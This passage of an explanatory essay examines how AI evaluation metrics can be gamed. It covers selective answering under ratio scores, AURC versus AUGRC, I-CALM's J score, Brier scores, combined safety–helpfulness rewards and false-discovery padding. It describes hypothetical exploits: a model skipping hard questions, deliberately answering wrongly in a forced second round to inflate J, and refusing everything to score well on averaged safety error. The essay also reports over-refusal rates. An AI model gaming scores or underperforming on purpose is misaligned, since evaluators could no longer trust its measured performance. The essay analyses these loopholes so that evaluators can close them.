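One hundred questions have about $10^{30}$ possible subsets, too many for a system to compare. But it can game a rate without a clever search, by repeatedly dropping the items below the current average. Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992) proved in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems* that the number of rounds grows at most with the logarithm of the product of the number of items and the largest coefficient. When items can be chosen independently, as here, each round only requires comparing each item with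 the current average.

Matsui and colleagues rule out the empty set because its denominator would be zero. An evaluator can go further and require at least 70 answers. A model then maximizes its accuracy on attempted questions by answering the 70 it is most likely to get right.

Under a ratio metric, the minimum chance of being right at which answering a question raises the score also changes with the model. If the model's chance on the 40 easiest questions rises from 90% to 99%, this threshold rises to 99% under accuracy on attempted questions and to 33.9% under the F-score, even though the other 60 questions and the harm a wrong answer does are unchanged.

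A ratio is sometimes the right metric. Matsui and colleagues mention profit per unit of time as a common measure of efficiency. Someone who is paid by the job and has an endless supply of jobs should turn down any that pays less per hour than the best average they can maintain, because they can earn more by spending the time on other jobs. But a model that leaves a test question blank doesn't get a better question in exchange. So a ratio makes much more sense when the denominator is a scarce resource that can earn the same return elsewhere than when it only counts attempts.

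### Averaging over every cut-off

If nobody knows how to weigh wrong answers against unanswered ones, an evaluator can test a system at every confidence cut-off. The system gives an answer and a confidence for each question, and the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident. The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted answers changes with coverage, the share of answers accepted. In the example, the error rate is 10% at 40% coverage, 22.9% at 70% and 40% at full coverage. A hospital that can send only three cases in ten to a specialist would look at the error rate at 70% coverage.

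Two systems' curves can cross, so researchers who want a ranking usually reduce each curve to one number. The most common choice is the area under the curve (AURC), which is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC can give a better score to a system that is worse in every respect they consider relevant.

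Suppose two systems each answer 20 questions. System A makes two errors, on its most confident answer and its least confident one. System B makes three, on its 9th, 10th and 11th most confident answers. Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Lower is better for the two areas.

| System | Accuracy | Ranking quality | AURC | AUGRC |
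|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| B | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.083 |

System A is more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better, but B gets the better AURC, again because the denominator changes. A's top-ranked answer is wrong, which adds 1/1 to the error rate when the evaluator accepts one answer, 1/2 with two, 1/3 with three, and so on, for a total of about 3.6 over the 20 cut-offs. An error in tenth place adds only about 0.77.

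Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all the questions at every cut-off instead of by the accepted ones. They call the area under this new curve AUGRC. An error in first place now counts 20/20 and one in tenth place 11/20, and A comes out ahead. For large tests, AUGRC depends only on accuracy $a$ and ranking quality $R$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

AUGRC falls whenever the accuracy $a$ or the ranking quality $R$ improves. The model tested on 100 questions has $a = 0.6$ and $R = 0.825$, which gives an AUGRC of 0.122. At the same accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 0.08 and a random one 0.20, so the model's confidence ranking is about two thirds of the way from random to perfect.

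The choice of metric also matters on real data. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method scored better on AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones were mostly responsible for its worse AURC. Those pictures were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the errors may not have been the system's fault.

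Still, some people would want confident errors to count heavily, because users are most likely to act on them. AURC does this, but nobody chose how much weight those errors get. AUGRC's drawback is that it averages over cut-offs no user would want, such as accepting 2% of answers. Traub and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who knows which range of cut-offs matters could use only the area over that range.

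Averaging also makes AUGRC harder to game by not answering. If a system could choose a single cut-off, it could minimize wrong answers divided by all questions by answering nothing. AUGRC removes that choice by averaging over every level of coverage up to 100%. It still needs a fixed list of questions, because adding easy ones improves the score. AUGRC also uses only the order of the confidences, not their values. A system that reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect ranking, but a user who wants answers with at least a 75% chance of being right would see all the wrong ones too.

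### Asking again after an abstention

Many language models don't give a confidence for the questions they decline. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) find out what a model would have said by asking twice. The model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, a second prompt requires its best guess. The score, $J$, is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld plus the share of right answers that it gave the first time, minus 1.

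In the example, forced guesses would bring the totals to 60 right and 40 wrong whatever the model does first.

| Answered at first | Errors withheld | Right answers given | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Best 70 | 60% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Best 40 | 90% | 60% | 0.50 |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 |

$J$ works like the balanced score for refusals, except that a model that answers everything, refuses everything or abstains at random scores zero instead of 50. It is a good test of whether a model declines the right questions, but the tie between 70 and 40 answers shows its weakness as a target. Withholding an answer that has chance $q$ of being right adds $(1-q)/40$ to the first share and takes $q/60$ from the second, so it raises $J$ when $q$ is below 60%. In general, the threshold is the model's own accuracy when it answers everything, so $J$, like a ratio, fixes the tradeoff between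 errors and withheld answers regardless of how much harm an error does. A model that is right 90% of the time would raise $J$ by withholding answers with an 85% chance of being right, even where an error would do little harm.

Zong and colleagues used the score to test a prompt that asks for a confidence level, includes principles about truthfulness, and lists payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. They tested Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. A simpler prompt that let the model say "I don't know" gave an error rate of 12.1%, by far the lowest for that model, but the model answered only 0.2% of the questions and its $J$ was 0.006. With the full prompt, it answered 44.7% of the questions, with an error rate of 51.5% and a $J$ of 0.490.

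The main baseline was a cut-off on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. The new prompt lowered $J$ from 0.482 to 0.444 for GPT-5 mini, but raised it from 0.328 to 0.380 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.275 to 0.490 for Llama. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7%, which is the mean of the three percentage changes. Comparing the average scores instead gives 21%. The first figure is higher because Llama's large gain is divided by the lowest starting score.

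The models responded only loosely to the announced rewards and penalties. When the penalty for an error rose from 1 to 100, the confidence needed to answer should have risen from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 mini still withheld about 48% of the answers it would have gotten wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%, although the model should then have declined every question.

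The remaining exploit is to answer badly in the second round. Suppose the model answers its best 40 questions and then deliberately gets the other 60 wrong. Over both rounds, it has 36 right answers and 64 wrong ones. It withheld 94% of its errors in the first round and gave all of its right answers, so $J$ rises from 0.50 to 0.94 without any benefit to the user. The models in this study weren't being trained on $J$, so they had no incentive to do this. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini was eventually right on about 45% of the questions with the new prompt, compared with 46% for the confidence cut-off. For Llama the figures are about 27% and 30%, so slightly worse second guesses may have raised its $J$. An evaluator can watch for this by reporting accuracy over both rounds, and a trainer would also have to reward right answers in the second round.

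### A confidence for every answer

Another way to avoid a single cut-off is to score the confidence itself. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true chance of being right. One example is the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated confidence, where lower is better. In the 100-question example, a model that reports 90%, 60% and 20% on the right questions has an expected Brier score of 0.156. If it reported 60% for every question, which is also correct on average, its expected score would be 0.24.

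The Brier score has a close connection to the net score. Terven and colleagues use a version in which a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one earns $-t$ and a blank earns 0, which sets the bar for answering at $t$. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that the system answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above $t$. Averaging its score over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

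$$\int_0^c (Y - t)\,dt = cY - \frac{c^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,Y - (Y-c)^2\,\right].$$

The net score averaged over every possible bar is (accuracy − Brier score) / 2. This is 0.222 for the model with three levels of confidence and 0.18 for the model that always reports 60%.

The accuracy term also closes a loophole in the Brier score, which lets a model get a perfect score by always being wrong and reporting 0% confidence. This loophole led Che and colleagues to add a reward for correctness. Under the averaged net score, that strategy earns 0, while an honest answer with chance $q$ of being correct earns $q^2/2$.

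Traub and colleagues object that the Brier score mixes two abilities, telling right answers from wrong ones and estimating accurately how likely each answer is to be right. Experiments by Terven and colleagues show how much the second can affect the score. They used 500 questions with known answers to convert a model's raw confidence into better probabilities. On TriviaQA this lowered the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189, but ranking quality stayed at 0.779, so the system was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The change could therefore help someone who applies a fixed confidence threshold a lot, but not someone who only sorts answers by confidence.

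Probabilities that are accurate on one set of questions may be inaccurate on another. On NQ-Open, where the trained selector scored worse than showing no answers, it still ranked answers better than the original filter (0.787 to 0.648) and had a lower Brier score (0.172 to 0.237). With the confidence threshold at 65%, only about 54% of the answers it showed were right. The conversion to probabilities came from TriviaQA and made the selector overconfident on the new questions. Scoring confidence encourages honest estimates on the questions used for training or testing, but the evaluator still has to check those estimates on questions like the ones users ask.

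### Combining two goals

A system often has to do well on two goals, such as safety and helpfulness, and how a developer combines the two scores affects which version looks best. The table compares four imaginary versions of a model, scored from 0 to 1 on each goal.

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
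| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Version A has the highest average, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. The average ranks versions in the same order as a sum, which trades the goals at a fixed rate of one point of safety for one point of helpfulness unless the designer adds weights. With a product, the rate depends on the current scores. Version A could give up 0.01 of safety for a little over 0.005 of helpfulness without lowering its product, while C would need slightly more than 0.01. With a minimum, no gain in the higher score makes up for a loss in the lower one.

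The minimum guards against total refusal as well as the product does, but in training it gives no reward for improving the higher score. If C became perfectly safe without becoming more helpful, its minimum would still be 0.70. The minimum also needs scores on comparable scales. If the grader's helpfulness scores were all a fifth higher, the minimum would rank B above C, but the product's ranking would stay the same. Like the product, the minimum doesn't guarantee safety, since it ranks C above the perfectly safe A.

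The result also depends on whether the developer combines the scores before or after averaging over responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are safe but useless, scoring 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and the other half are helpful but dangerous, with the scores reversed. Both averages are 0.5, so their product is 0.25 and their minimum is 0.5. Multiplying the two scores for each response first, as OpenAI's safe-completion reward does, gives zero for every response. Developers can't combine scores this way when the safety score comes from harmful prompts and the helpfulness score from harmless ones.

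Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, train with a mixed reward. On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score. On harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty. Suppose a needless refusal scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, and a good answer scores 0.9 on all three. The refusal would score higher on safety alone, but under the mixed reward it gets 0.6 and the answer gets 0.9. The refusal's reward is still fairly high because the rule reduces to a plain average when safety is the highest of the three scores.

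In a test on Qwen3-8B, the model refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained with both safeguards. It refused 7.8% without the separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and 6.6% without the safeguard that kept it close to its original behavior on harmless prompts. Both safeguards therefore seem to help, though the test doesn't compare the minimum with a product or a plain average.

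The same researchers report their results as a simple average, which, like a sum, lets good scores on some parts offset a bad score on another. Their "safety error" averages the rates of harmful responses on three sets of prompts with the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts. A model that refused everything would score 0% on the first three and 100% on the last, for an average of 25%. On one of their four main models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, that would beat seven of the nine versions they tested, including the untrained model at 43.7%. Their own method still does better, at 16.3%, and the separate columns show that it refuses few safe prompts, so the weakness of the average doesn't overturn their result.

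### Padding a list of discoveries

Statisticians encounter padding when they test thousands of hypotheses at once, such as whether each of many genes is linked to a disease. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no link. A 2015 Simply Statistics post, whose title is about making any p-value significant, describes the false discovery rate as the expected ratio of false discoveries to all discoveries. The denominator of this ratio also varies, because the number of discoveries depends on the data and on what the researcher decides to test.

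The standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the first $k$ as discoveries. Suppose a researcher tests 100 genes, none of which is linked to the disease. The smallest p-value would usually have to be below 0.0005 to count as a discovery, and the chance of reporting any discoveries is about 5%.

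Now the researcher adds 100 genes whose links to the disease are already well established, with p-values close to zero. These take the first 100 places, and the best of the original genes comes 101st out of 200, so it needs a p-value of only $0.05 \times 101/200$, or about 0.025. With 100 independent tests, the chance that at least one worthless gene passes is over 90%. The list will contain two or three false discoveries on average, about 2.5% of the total and well within the promised 5%, even though every new discovery on it is false.

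The guarantee covers the whole list, not just the part that interests the reader. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) cites a 2001 paper by Finner and Roters for the reverse of this trick, in which keeping only some of the discoveries can push the false discovery rate above the guaranteed level. Here, removing the 100 established genes from the list afterwards would leave only errors.

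Goeman and Solari propose letting researchers choose any set of hypotheses and giving them an upper limit on how many in it are false. The limits hold for all possible sets at once, with 95% confidence, so they stay valid even if a researcher chooses the set after seeing the data. The method tests combinations as well as single hypotheses. In one of their examples, which has three hypotheses, the data are not strong enough to confirm the second or the third alone, but a researcher who follows up on both can be confident that at least one is true.

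Padding doesn't help against this method, because adding established genes can never lower the limit for the new ones. In the example with 100 worthless genes, the limit would usually allow for all 100 being false leads. The method requires a finite list of hypotheses drawn up in advance, and with weak data the limit may be too high to be useful.

With AI-generated findings, a simpler version of the same check is to calculate the rate for the new items alone. For Anthropic's software flaws, that would be the share of previously unreported findings that were confirmed as flaws.
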